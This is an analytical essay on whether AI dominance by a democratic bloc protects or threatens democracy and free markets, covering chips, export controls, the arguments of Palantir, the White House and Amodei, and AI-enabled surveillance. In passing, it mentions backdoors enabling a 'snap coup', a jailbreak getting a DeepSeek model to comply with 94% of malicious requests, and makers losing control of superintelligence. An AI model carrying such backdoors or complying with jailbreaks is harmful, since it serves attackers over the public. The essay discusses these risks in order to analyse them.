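# Whether AI dominance by one bloc secures or endangers democracy and free markets

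## What it would mean for one bloc to dominate AI

Some political leaders, AI companies and strategists hold that democracies must dominate artificial intelligence, because superior power protected free societies in the past. Others argue that concentrating AI power in any one state or coalition could produce rule that nobody can check, including inside the democracies that hold that power. Who is right depends largely on what "dominate" means, which can be anything from having this year's best model to being able to disarm every other army.

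A bloc is one state, or a group of states acting together on AI, along with the companies under their jurisdiction. The definition includes companies because they, far more than governments, build the most capable AI systems and own the machines that run them. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) describe one such bloc, a group of democracies that they think has a narrow window to pull ahead in AI infrastructure. The United States or China acting alone would also count.

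### The United States, China and compute

In late 2026, the United States and China are far ahead of every other country in AI, according to *Geopolitics of AI* by the research group Epoch AI. S&P Global Ratings, a credit-rating firm, divides the field into power, chips, infrastructure, models and applications, and finds China ahead in two of these layers and behind in two, according to The Tribune's *US-China AI race could face financial setbacks, mass layoffs*. Electricity is China's great strength. The Freedom Frequency's *America and China* reports that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. China's great weakness is chips. Being "ahead in AI" usually means having the most capable models, and a bloc can be ahead in that sense while trailing in something it will need later.

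The shortage of chips matters so much because developers need compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems. (The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also includes software in the term.) Training is a long process in which a model learns from huge quantities of data. Running the finished model, known as inference, uses chips again every time somebody makes a request. A country short of compute therefore has weaker models and can run fewer copies of them. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) notes that the chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each and that demand exceeds supply. Very few firms can make them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), Nvidia, the American chip designer, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

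That bottleneck makes compute the ingredient of AI that a government can most easily withhold. Unlike ideas, chips are physical goods that customs officers can try to stop at the border. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes for itself. American export controls explain part of that gap, but smugglers evade them. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of all the compute China had.

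### From a lead to dominance

A bloc's lead in AI is how far its capability is ahead of others', which analysts usually measure as the number of months the follower needs to match what the leader has today. A bloc with a lead dominates only if its AI advantage is so large and lasting that no outside power can resist or balance it on matters the bloc cares about.

Current estimates put the United States roughly a few months ahead of China in AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes a scenario two years on in which the United States still has a small lead but the balance of power shifts towards China. The Chinese state puts its slightly weaker models to use faster in its economy, army and hacking units, and Chinese firms sell cheap, good-enough systems across the developing world. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, competes with Chinese laboratories and so has a commercial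 stake in the export controls it recommends. A short lead is still useful. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners early access to a model that is very good at finding software flaws, and the makers of the Firefox browser used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. But that kind of advantage lasts only until the other side has the same tool.

If the lead were two years, the top of the 12-to-24-month range that Anthropic hopes for, China would have nothing comparable to a 2028 American breakthrough until 2030. Anthropic expects a leader with that advantage to set most of the rules for AI, attract more allies and deter aggression. The follower would be badly placed, but it would still have nuclear weapons, an army, exports that other countries need, and AI that was the best in the world two years earlier. It could refuse to comply, retaliate or look for partners.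 Anthropic dislikes calling this contest a "race" because a race has a finish line after which one side has won for good.

A bloc that no rival can resist is another matter. Strategists speak of a "decisive strategic advantage". Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, sorted published expert statements into camps, and the camp they label the "dominance doctrine" expects such an advantage to arrive in steps:

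1. AI systems take over the work of AI research. The best existing systems then set the pace of improvement, so whoever owns them pulls away, and a small head start grows where it would once have shrunk.
2. The leader turns its better AI into weapons, such as missile defences that defeat nuclear retaliation, cyberattacks that disable the retaliatory forces beforehand, and very large coordinated swarms of drones.
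3. The leader can now neutralise any opponent at little cost to itself, or merely threaten to. It uses that power to shut down every other AI programme, which makes its position permanent.

The length of a bloc's lead is a poor guide to whether it has reached this point. According to the dominance doctrine, a lead of a few months could be enough if AI research sped up sharply during that time. A bloc could also stay two years ahead for decades without becoming impossible to resist, because its rivals' bombs still worked.

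Many experts expect that no bloc will achieve such dominance. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine", whose adherents think AI will automate a great deal of work without yielding any weapon that lets one actor prevail over all others. They also describe an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents think superintelligence (AI that surpasses the brightest people in every domain) would confer overwhelming power but expect its makers to lose control of it, so the bloc that built it would not dominate. Asking whether one bloc's dominance would be good for freedom therefore assumes that such dominance is possible and that humans would hold it, and both assumptions are open to dispute.

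### Hegemons and singletons

The encyclopedia entry *Hegemon and Hegemony* defines a hegemon as a state with the economic, political and military power to set and enforce the prevailing rules among states, but without an empire's formal control over them. The late Roman Republic was a hegemon over the kingdoms around the Mediterranean. Their kings ran their own internal affairs, but they could not join alliances hostile to Rome or start wars without the Senate's consent. The usual modern example is the United States in the twentieth century.

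American hegemony had limits, however. The Soviet Union built a nuclear arsenal and an alliance of its own, and for four decades Washington had to take account of both. Dominance, in the sense used here, goes further than hegemony because a dominant bloc would have no such rival.

The most extreme form of dominance would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency has at least two powers: it can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. Under this definition, a singleton could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship.

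Dominance requires less than a singleton does. It concerns only a bloc's power over outsiders, so a coalition of democracies could dominate other countries even while its members quarrelled constantly or one of them faced a coup it could not prevent. A dominant bloc might also have no interest in how other countries tax or draw their borders. Still, a dominant bloc may easily become a singleton. Bostrom thought that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop others from catching up, particularly in the technologies its security depends on.

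He did not regard singletons as bad in themselves. A world with one highest authority could end arms races, which a world of independent powers may be unable to do. His main worry was that if a singleton went bad, nothing outside it could limit the damage. When an ordinary state stagnates or turns vicious, other states can overtake it or intervene, some of its people can emigrate, foreign technology still gets in, and would-be reformers can point to a better example. Dominance short of a singleton would probably remove some of these safeguards and leave others. For example, people could still leave for a freer country, but no country could intervene against the dominant power.

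### Two parts of democracy, two parts of free markets

Democracy is government that citizens can remove in fair elections and that courts, legislatures and rights constrain between elections. Elections and constraints usually go together, but a country can have one without the other. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez's allies in the legislature enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32 in 2004 and filled the new seats with supporters, after which the court did little to check him. Voters could still defeat him, and in 2007 they rejected his proposed changes to the constitution. But after the opposition won the legislature in 2015, the same court stripped it of most of its power. British Hong Kong had the opposite combination for most of its history, with independent courts and a governor whom London appointed and residents could not vote out.

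The same goes for free markets, which require both open trade across borders and competition at home, where neither the state nor one firm decides who may enter. China trades with nearly the whole world, yet The Freedom Frequency describes its prominent technology entrepreneurs as cowed since 2020, when Beijing turned its regulators on Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, and others. American AI policy has the opposite combination. Washington restricts trade by banning the sale of the best chips to China, but Nvidia faces competition at home from Google and Amazon, which make their own chips. It is unclear how healthy that competition is, since five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count.

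A bloc that seeks AI dominance by withholding chips restricts trade from the start. Defenders of this strategy can reply that the restriction is narrow and protects open trade in everything else. That may be right, but it is a claim about the strategy's consequences and needs evidence.

### Whose freedom is at stake

Dominance would affect at least three groups: the citizens of the leading state, the citizens of its allies, and everyone else. Their positions differ enough that a claim like "AI dominance secures democracy" is unclear unless the speaker specifies whose democracy.

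Citizens of the leading state gain the most obvious protection, since no foreign power could conquer or blackmail them. They can also use votes and courts to restrain the people in charge of the AI, as long as those institutions keep working. But Amadori and colleagues say that a group controlling a superintelligence might be powerful enough to ignore the usual checks and balances, and that an engineer who had planted a hidden back door in the system might be able to stage what they call a "snap coup".

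Allies would share the dominant bloc's protection from outside attack, but their citizens would have no say in who governs its leading country. If the United States led the bloc, Japanese and Dutch citizens would rely on American goodwill for access to the AI systems on which their economies and defence had come to depend. Some allies now have bargaining power, because the United States needs Taiwan's chip factories and those factories need Dutch machines. It is hard to say how long that leverage would last, since a bloc leader with very advanced AI might learn to make the chips and the machines at home.

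Everyone else has neither a vote nor an alliance, including the people of the rival power, most of the developing world and any democracy that stays outside the coalition. Xi Jinping appealed to them in July 2026, when he warned that unequal access to the technology could create "new historical injustices" and said that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). Xi runs a one-party state and leads the main rival of the United States, so he is not a disinterested advocate of self-government, but the merits of the complaint do not depend on who makes it.

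A bloc too powerful for any outside state to resist could protect its own voters from foreign dictators, but the same power would leave elected governments outside the bloc unable to refuse its demands. Suppose one of those governments wants to tax foreign AI companies or buy its AI systems from somebody else, and the bloc objects. The country could go on holding fair elections while the winners had less and less to decide. Dominance would then secure democracy inside the bloc while weakening it elsewhere, and a count of the countries that hold elections would not show the loss.

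### The alternatives to democratic dominance

Whether dominance by a democratic bloc is attractive also depends on what would happen without it. The three main alternatives are dominance by an authoritarian bloc, rough parity between the leading powers, and control shared among several powers. An argument that democratic dominance is better than one of these may not show that it is better than the others. For example, someone who strongly prefers American dominance to Chinese dominance can, without contradiction, prefer parity to both.

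Advocates of a democratic lead in AI most fear dominance by an authoritarian bloc. Anthropic counts the prospect of the Chinese Communist Party leading in AI among the greatest threats to a good transition to powerful AI. However, the company's two scenarios for 2028 are a large American lead and near-parity, so they do not directly compare American with Chinese dominance.

Under rough parity, each side can still resist the other, and most of the safeguards on Bostrom's list keep working. People living under an authoritarian power gain little from this, since their rulers have the same AI as everyone else. Anthropic argues that a close race also makes AI less safe, because companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. That seems plausible, although a bloc with a two-year lead could also convince itself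 that it needs to hurry.

Shared control would mean that several powers jointly govern the most capable AI. The arrangement could range from common limits with inspections to a single joint institution. Bostrom suggests that a singleton the world set up in advance could spread the benefits more fairly than one a winner imposed afterwards, though everything would still depend on one institution working well. Shared control looks politically difficult. The Daily Jagran reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump called the United States the world leader in superintelligence and said that it opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Xi talks about a "symphony of international cooperation", and his proposals include an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for the BRICS group of emerging economies. These would give poorer countries an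 alternative to American systems, but they would not give other countries a say over China's.

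## The argument that free societies must hold superior AI power

The best-known arguments for democratic dominance in AI come from the software company Palantir, the Trump administration and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. They disagree about a good deal, and none of them sets out the reasoning step by step. Put together, their case needs five premises:

1. AI will decide which countries are militarily and economically strong.
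2. An authoritarian government that led in AI would use it to repress its own people and coerce other countries.
3. The hard power of democracies, meaning their ability to coerce by military or economic means, protected free societies in the past.
4. Democracies can gain an advantage in AI and keep it at an acceptable risk.
5. They will stay democratic, and restrained towards others, while they hold that advantage.

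If all five claims are true, free societies have good reason to seek superior AI power. The first two alone show only that China should not get far ahead. Rough parity would also prevent that, so the case for superiority also requires a reason to reject parity.

Amodei gives the same reason as his company, that a close race makes AI less safe. In early 2025 he told Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast, that with a two-year lead the United States could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. This is a reason to want enough of a lead to allow time for safety work, but not yet a reason to want an advantage that nobody can resist. In the same interview, Amodei said that a gap of more than two years is not feasible.

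### AI as the source of national strength

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), pictures powerful AI as a virtual country of 100 million geniuses in a data centre. Its owner could assign 10 million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and intelligence, and still have 60 million left for everything else. He thinks a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. The White House claims more broadly, in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's standards and reap the economic and military benefits.

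Anthropic argues that an advantage in AI could spread to other fields. Better models speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials, so the leader in AI pulls ahead there too. New military capabilities also arrive faster than before, because when a model gets better at finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, the government that controls it can deploy the improvement within weeks.

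All this is plausible, but a country with superior AI still needs factories. AI that can do the work of ten million brilliant drone designers is worth less to a country that cannot build drones in quantity. Anthropic partly concedes this. It lists four fronts in the competition: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and a country's political stability while its economy changes. It ranks intelligence first, but in its own near-parity scenario China gains ground through faster adoption.

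Anthropic worries about an authoritarian government having this strength mainly because powerful AI may end rulers' dependence on enforcers, the soldiers, police and officials who carry out their orders. That dependence has always limited how much repression rulers could manage. In Xinjiang, Anthropic notes, Chinese security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric records and monitoring of communications, and China exports such technology to other autocrats. How much AI has strengthened such governments is an empirical question. But if machines can replace enforcers, they can do so for any government that owns them, including an elected one.

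### Hard power and the long peace

Alexander Karp and Nicholas Zamiska argue mainly from history in *The Technological Republic* (2025). Karp is chief executive and Zamiska head of corporate affairs at Palantir, which builds software for defence and intelligence agencies. They recall that Silicon Valley's early growth came from military work. For a time after the Second World War, all of the US Navy's ballistic missiles came from Santa Clara County, California. Later the region's engineers turned to advertising, shopping and photo-sharing apps, and many now refuse to work for the armed forces that protect them.

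Karp and Zamiska want these engineers to return and build the drone swarms and robots they expect to dominate future battlefields. They say that only a union of the state and the software industry will keep the United States and its allies "as dominant in this century as they were in the last". They also argue that voters will forgive a political class many failures, but not an inability to use technology to deliver growth and security, so a democracy that falls behind may lose legitimacy with its own public as well as lose wars.

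In April 2026 Palantir condensed the book into 22 points and posted them on X. They had drawn 32 million views within days, as the Fortune reporter Marco Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures 'harmful' and 'middling'*. Five of the points in Palantir's *The Technological Republic, in brief* bear directly on AI and power:

- Free societies cannot prevail by moral appeal alone. They need hard power, and in this century they will build it on software.
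- Adversaries will develop AI weapons whatever Americans decide, so the question is who builds them and for what purpose.
- The atomic age is ending, and a new era of deterrence built on AI is about to begin.
- American power made possible an extraordinarily long peace, nearly a century without a military conflict between great powers.
- The disarmament of Germany after the war was an overcorrection, and Japan's pacifism could shift the balance of power in Asia. Both should end.

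The argument depends most on its claim about peace, which is imprecise. Only 81 years separate 1945 from 2026, and Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea during that time. Peace also doesn't guarantee freedom. Eastern Europe had no great-power war between 1945 and 1989, but it had no free elections for most of that time. The argument for democratic dominance requires that American power kept free societies free, which is a question for the historical record. A well-known rival explanation for the long peace is that nuclear weapons made great powers afraid to fight. If that explanation is even half right, the end of the atomic age would be alarming, yet Palantir announces it as an opening for AI.

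The international-relations scholar Daniel Drezner, in *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild* (2026), mostly agrees with Palantir about American power and the long peace but objects to much of the rest. He says that soft power, the ability to get one's way by attraction, is not "soaring rhetoric" and that its most important component may be a reputation for competent policy. He finds the argument that adversaries will build AI weapons anyway "awfully high-schoolish", because it amounts to "everyone is doing it". He thinks a better argument would be that AI greatly enhances military power, which might be true, although the technology still has many kinks. He flatly denies that the atomic age is ending, because an AI arms race would not end the nuclear one.

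Palantir's defenders can answer some of this if they give up the slogans. Palantir asked for hard power in addition to moral appeal, and a reputation for competence does not stop an invading army, though it may win a country friends. The case for AI weapons also does not depend on copying what everyone else does, because if only one side abstains, the other will still have the weapons.

That reply holds if the adversary would go ahead regardless. If each side could verify that the other was holding back, an agreement might serve both better than a race. Even without an agreement, the reply only shows that democracies need enough AI weapons to deter an attack, which is much less than the power to overwhelm every rival.

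Drezner seems to be right about nuclear weapons, and the point matters more than he suggests. If nuclear weapons still deter, an American lead in AI would not let Washington dictate to Beijing, and a Chinese lead would not let Beijing conquer the United States. Each side would then gain less by leading and risk less by falling behind. Nuclear weapons could protect even a country whose other military technology was far behind. Defenders of dominance can respond that AI will one day neutralise nuclear retaliation, but that forecast needs its own evidence.

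### An American alliance or a coalition of democracies

The White House makes the argument in openly national terms. Donald Trump's foreword calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and the plan compares the contest with the space race and promises a golden age for the American people. The plan treats allies mainly as customers. It says the United States should export everything from chips to finished applications to all countries willing to join "America's AI alliance", because otherwise they will buy from its rivals.

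The White House also wants allies to copy American export controls and not "backfill", that is, sell China what American companies may not. Against allies that do, it proposes using secondary tariffs and the Foreign Direct Product Rule, under which Washington claims authority over goods that foreign firms make with American technology. Its conditions for the export deals are security requirements and standards that the United States approves, and an absolute monarchy could meet them.

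Amodei's coalition strategy, which he also calls an "entente", requires more of its members. He first set it out in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer a share of the technology's benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support. Eventually even its worst adversaries would find it better to take the bargain than to keep competing.

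The 2026 essay proposes that members share chips and chipmaking machines freely and work together to deny them to adversaries. They would defend each other and ensure that together they had enough drones, cyberdefences and classified computing power. They would coordinate safety rules so that companies face compatible standards, harmonise drug approval so that new medicines reach patients sooner, and help one another through waves of job losses. In return, every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt domestic safeguards against the abuse of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Like-minded democracies would join first, followed by less natural partners willing to meet the standards and, ideally, the whole world.

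Amodei says that each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, but he also wants the coalition to make clear the disadvantages of staying outside. These aims are in tension because, if AI matters as much as he expects, a country that cannot get chips has little real choice about joining. The coalition's rules on surveillance and weapons, even if they are good, also greatly limit a member's authority over its own affairs.

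A critic in the magazine Current Affairs complains that Amodei divides the world too simply into good democracies and bad autocracies, and accuses the current American government of invading one country and trying to starve another. The admission standards are a partial answer, since on paper they would bind the United States too. But it is hard to see how they would work in practice, because the other members could not easily expel the country that designs most of the chips and builds the best models.

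Palantir takes a third view of allies. It wants Germany and Japan to rearm, which would make them less dependent on American protection. This is in slight tension with its praise for American power. If peace depended on one protector, but leaving other countries disarmed was still a mistake, then concentrating strength in a single country has drawbacks that even its admirers can see.

### Selling chips abroad

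The White House and Amodei both want to keep advanced chips out of China. Nvidia objects that every chip it cannot sell there creates demand for its Chinese competitor Huawei. When Schneider raised this objection, Amodei granted that China would probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. But he considered this almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period for the balance of power to fall between 2026 and 2030. He wanted to ban even the H20, a less capable Nvidia chip that is unsuitable for training models but good at running them.

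Huawei is still far behind Nvidia. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' plans which projected that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also cites an estimate that, with stricter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. These figures are the best support for the premise that democracies can gain and keep an advantage.

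Chinese companies can also build good models without buying banned chips. Anthropic complains that they rent the chips in data centres in Southeast Asia, which American law permits because it covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. They also practise distillation, in which a company collects huge numbers of answers from somebody else's model and trains its own to imitate them. The controls can therefore be very effective at limiting China's chip supply but much less effective at limiting its AI.

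Amodei told Schneider that American companies should sell Chinese users access to their models over the internet for work such as developing cancer drugs or producing energy more efficiently, while blocking requests about nuclear weapons or tracking submarines. A seller can withdraw this access at any moment, whereas a country that owns enough chips can train one model after another. The proposal makes his position less harsh than it first sounds, but Chinese hospitals and power companies could use the best AI only for as long as an American company allowed it.

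Amodei and the White House disagree more clearly about exports to everyone else. He criticises treating AI as a tool of trade policy to spread an American "technology stack" around the world, because he thinks AI will reset geopolitics at least as much as nuclear weapons did. But a month earlier, in May 2026, his own company, Anthropic, had urged Washington to promote AI exports and lock in American infrastructure abroad before Chinese suppliers could gain a foothold. The two positions are compatible if exports go only to countries that accept the coalition's terms, but Anthropic's recommendation on exports mentions no such terms.

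### How long the lead should last

The White House wants to "retain dominance" and turn America's current advantage into an enduring alliance. It does not say at what point the American lead would be large enough. Karp and Zamiska consider the issue on a timescale of centuries.

Amodei's answer is less settled. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he wrote that the coalition's advantage might be temporary, but he hoped that democracies could make it durable, an "eternal 1991". A few months later he told Schneider that the plan was not to crush America's adversaries, which he doubted would work. He said the United States should use a lead of at most two years to negotiate from strength, and that in the long run the world would need some kind of international governance of AI. In his 2026 essay he wrote that the coalition should put democracies in a position to "contain and outcompete" repressive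 governments that refuse to join.

Anthropic's scenario of a successful 2028 makes it harder to read the argument as calling for only a temporary lead. In that scenario, the American lead keeps growing because it attracts allies, who enlarge the market for American AI, which extends the lead further. A country in that position might still bargain away some of its advantage, but it would have less need to as its lead grew. Someone who wants a temporary lead should be able to say what would end it, and neither the scenario nor the 2026 essay gives a date or a condition.

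In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark calls the strategy of securing superior AI power for free societies fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. His judgment depends on whether anyone can turn a lead in AI into lasting control.

### Authors with something to sell

Palantir and Anthropic would both profit if governments took their advice. Palantir took on Project Maven, a military AI contract that Google declined to renew in 2018 after its employees protested. Karp and Zamiska tell engineers that they have a duty to help defend the nation, and their own company, Palantir, employs engineers to do that work. Palantir also sells to domestic agencies. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in 2025 it won a $30 million contract, without competitive bidding, to build an AI platform that identifies noncitizens and tracks deportations for US Immigration and Customs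 Enforcement.

Nvidia argues for selling more chips, which is how it makes money. Anthropic's interest is more mixed. Export controls hold back its Chinese competitors, but Amodei also asks for mandatory outside testing of the most capable models and for a government power to block unsafe ones, which would constrain Anthropic too. These rules might still favor large companies, which can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

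Companies on both sides of the chip question have money at stake, so their motives cannot settle it. Those motives are still a good reason to separate the measurements these companies report from their predictions. For instance, Anthropic reports that the American government's AI testing centre used a common jailbreaking technique to get a DeepSeek model to comply with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Other people can repeat that test. Anthropic's claim that the United States has a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" to secure its lead is a judgement, which readers have more reason to discount.

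### Staying democratic

The premise that democracies will stay democratic gets the least support. In the introduction to the Action Plan, the White House lists misuse and theft by malicious actors and unforeseen risks from AI as dangers, but not abuse by the government that holds the technology. The plan says that government policy must not interfere with free speech in AI systems. But it also tells agencies to buy language models only from developers whose systems are "objective", and purchasing officials will have to decide what that means.

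Amodei warns that AI's enormous power and rapid progress create a "perfect storm" for a surprise seizure of power. A fully automated drone army might obey illegal orders that professional soldiers may refuse. He would therefore make autonomous weapons answerable to courts and legislatures and ban their use at home. He would also stop the state from buying up citizens' data for mass analysis, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's own. He worries about companies too, since they can take on some of the powers of a state, as the East India Company did. He doubts that AI can safely be entrusted entirely to either companies or governments.

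Most of these proposals would need new laws. Until then, the premise rests on constitutions written with human soldiers and officials in mind.

The more AI determines which countries are strong, the more power it gives whoever controls it within a country. Advocates who warn that AI would give China overwhelming power therefore need to explain why it would be manageable in Washington's hands. Elections, courts and a free press may well be the reason, but in that case protecting them is at least as urgent as protecting the lead in AI.

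### What defenders of dominance have to show

Almost everyone in this debate agrees that dominance by an authoritarian bloc would be terrible. Defenders of democratic dominance must also show that seeking it prevents more harm than it causes. The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the comparison works.

Suppose that if democracies do not seek dominance, there is a 20% chance that an authoritarian bloc achieves it. There is also a 3% chance of capture at home, meaning that a leader, faction or company takes lasting, unchecked control of the leading democracy. In this example, seeking dominance lowers the chance of authoritarian dominance to 8% but raises the chance of capture to 10%, because it concentrates power and makes control of the state more valuable. For simplicity, assume that at most one of these disasters can happen.

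| Invented probabilities | Without seeking dominance | Seeking dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian dominance | 20% | 8% |
| Capture at home | 3% | 10% |
| Total before the effects of racing | 23% | 18% |
| Other catastrophe added by racing | 0% | 6% |
| Total | 23% | 24% |

If the two political disasters are equally bad, their probabilities can be added, and seeking dominance lowers the total by 5 percentage points. But if the race also makes developers careless and adds 6 points to the probability of another equally bad catastrophe, such as losing control of an AI system, seeking dominance raises the total by 1 point. Small changes in the estimates could reverse the result, and nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a few points.

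The answer also depends on how bad each outcome is. Someone who thinks authoritarian dominance is twice as bad as the other disasters should favour the policy despite the extra risk from racing. But whoever captured a dominant democracy would inherit its dominance, and no outside power could resist them. If that makes capture of a dominant state twice as bad as the other outcomes, the policy comes out 5 points behind, even without counting the extra risk from racing.

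Finally, democracies have options besides seeking dominance and doing nothing. Suppose they aimed only for a modest lead, with strict limits on their own governments, and that this left a 12% chance of authoritarian dominance and a 4% chance of capture. The total risk would be 16%, which is lower than the risk from seeking dominance even if racing added none. These figures are invented, like the earlier ones. But a defender of dominance has to show that it is better than the best available alternative, and the texts from Palantir, the White House and Anthropic mostly compare their plans with letting China win or catch up.

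## How AI strengthens authoritarian rule

How much democracies should risk to prevent authoritarian dominance depends partly on what AI does for an authoritarian government. If AI only makes the police somewhat more efficient, the government can still fall in the same ways as earlier ones. If AI can replace most of the police and soldiers, the government may be very hard to remove.

### Enforcers who can refuse

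A ruler who wants to arrest a crowd needs ministers, commanders, soldiers, police officers, prison guards and clerks to pass on or carry out the order, and any of them can refuse, leak the plan or change sides. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained Mikhail Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow, but the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

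Anthropic worries that powerful AI may end this dependence. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei adds that people often have limits to how inhumane they are willing to be, and that autocracies using AI would not face those limits.

Suppose a plan needs n people, and each independently refuses with a probability of 1%. In this toy model, the chance that all of them comply is 0.99^n, which falls exponentially as n grows.

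| People needed | Chance that all comply |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

If AI cut the number of people the plan needed from 1,000 to 10, the plan would go from almost hopeless to very likely to succeed, even if each person were no more likely to obey.

Real governments differ from this model because most orders can be carried out even if some people refuse. If 10 out of 1,000 riot police stay home, the other 990 can still clear a square. The model better fits a secret plan, which a single leak can ruin.

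Refusals also depend on one another, because soldiers watch what other soldiers do. In the extreme case where all 1,000 make the same choice, the chance that they all comply is 99%, the same as for one person. Rulers are therefore safer on most days than the model implies, but once refusal begins, it can spread through a whole army. Fear also changes each soldier's 1% chance of refusing. Soldiers who have seen a comrade shot for disobedience are less likely to disobey, while soldiers who expect the regime to fall may be more afraid of ending up on the losing side. AI could help a ruler prevent refusals by searching his officers' messages for signs of disloyalty.

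The percentages are therefore useless as forecasts. Even without them, the basic point holds that fewer people have the chance to stop a ruler if he needs fewer people to govern.

A ruler who relies on machines would still need people to build, repair and supervise them, and a handful of engineers who control a drone army could be a greater threat to that ruler than ten thousand conscripts. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because such states depend on the loyalty, honour and self-sacrifice of their security services, which machines lack. Autonomous systems may also behave in ways that their owners can neither predict nor punish, and automation leaves more citizens redundant and disaffected.

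The point about loyalty seems weak to the extent that a ruler needs only obedience, since a machine without loyalty also has no conscience. Unpredictability is a more serious problem. Amodei himself describes current AI models as unpredictable and difficult to control, and a dictator who can't be sure what his drones will do has good reason to keep some soldiers.

### Four tools, present and forecast

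Amodei worries most about four uses of AI: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. Governments already use early versions of some of these, but he is mostly forecasting what much more capable systems could do.

Fully autonomous weapons would replace human enforcers most directly. Amodei imagines a force of millions or billions of armed drones, each steered by its own AI and coordinated by a more powerful one, that could defeat any army and follow every citizen around. Drones have already changed the war in Ukraine, but they were not yet fully autonomous when he wrote in January 2026, and drones flown by human pilots still need people to act as enforcers.

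Of the ways AI strengthens authoritarian rule, surveillance is the furthest advanced. East Germany's secret police employed about 90,000 people in a country of 16 million, yet could read only a fraction of the mail. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes AI as greatly reducing the cost and labour of mass surveillance for any government that wants it, including those that run police departments in the United States. In Xinjiang, Chinese authorities already use AI to give people risk scores. Amodei forecasts that a powerful enough AI could break into almost any computer, read all the world's electronic communications, and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who have never said so.

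Chinese censors already use AI to filter social media in real time, and algorithms decide which posts people see. Amodei expects far stronger propaganda from personal AI agents, each of which learns about a user over years and gradually shapes all of their opinions. He thinks such agents could essentially brainwash many or even most people. This is the least supported of his four forecasts. His evidence is that today's chatbots have already drawn some users into delusions or romantic attachments. That shows AI can strongly influence some people, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could convert a population that knows who runs the chatbot.

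Finally, a government could ask AI for strategy. Amodei calls this a "virtual Bismarck", an adviser that would plan diplomacy, research and war, and work out how best to use the other three tools. Leaders can already consult chatbots, but AI that gives better advice than the best human strategists is still a forecast. Such an adviser would also make a ruler less dependent on human advisers, who can leak secrets and conspire.

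### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best measurements concern a much older kind of AI. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied facial recognition in China by putting together three sets of records:

- 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, which they took from a database of news reports
- nearly 3 million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019, including about 28,000 between public security agencies and facial-recognition firms
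- the software that 7,837 such firms registered with the government, and their export deals.

In 2018, a municipal police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

The economists first asked whether police buy AI in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (the level of government below a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases of facial recognition rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had hardly risen before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it rather than preparing for it.

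Something else, such as a booming local economy, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. To address this, the economists isolated the unrest that was due to the weather. On days when people are protesting somewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether people in a given place also protest, but have no obvious effect on what the police there buy three months later. This unrest led to an even larger rise in purchases, of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

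It is harder to establish whether the technology works, because police buy it where they expect trouble. The economists therefore compared how much protest increased in favourable weather in places with more or less police AI. One standard deviation more police AI cut this increase by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone did not reduce protest. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect either, which counts against the idea that well-run places simply buy more technology and have fewer protests.

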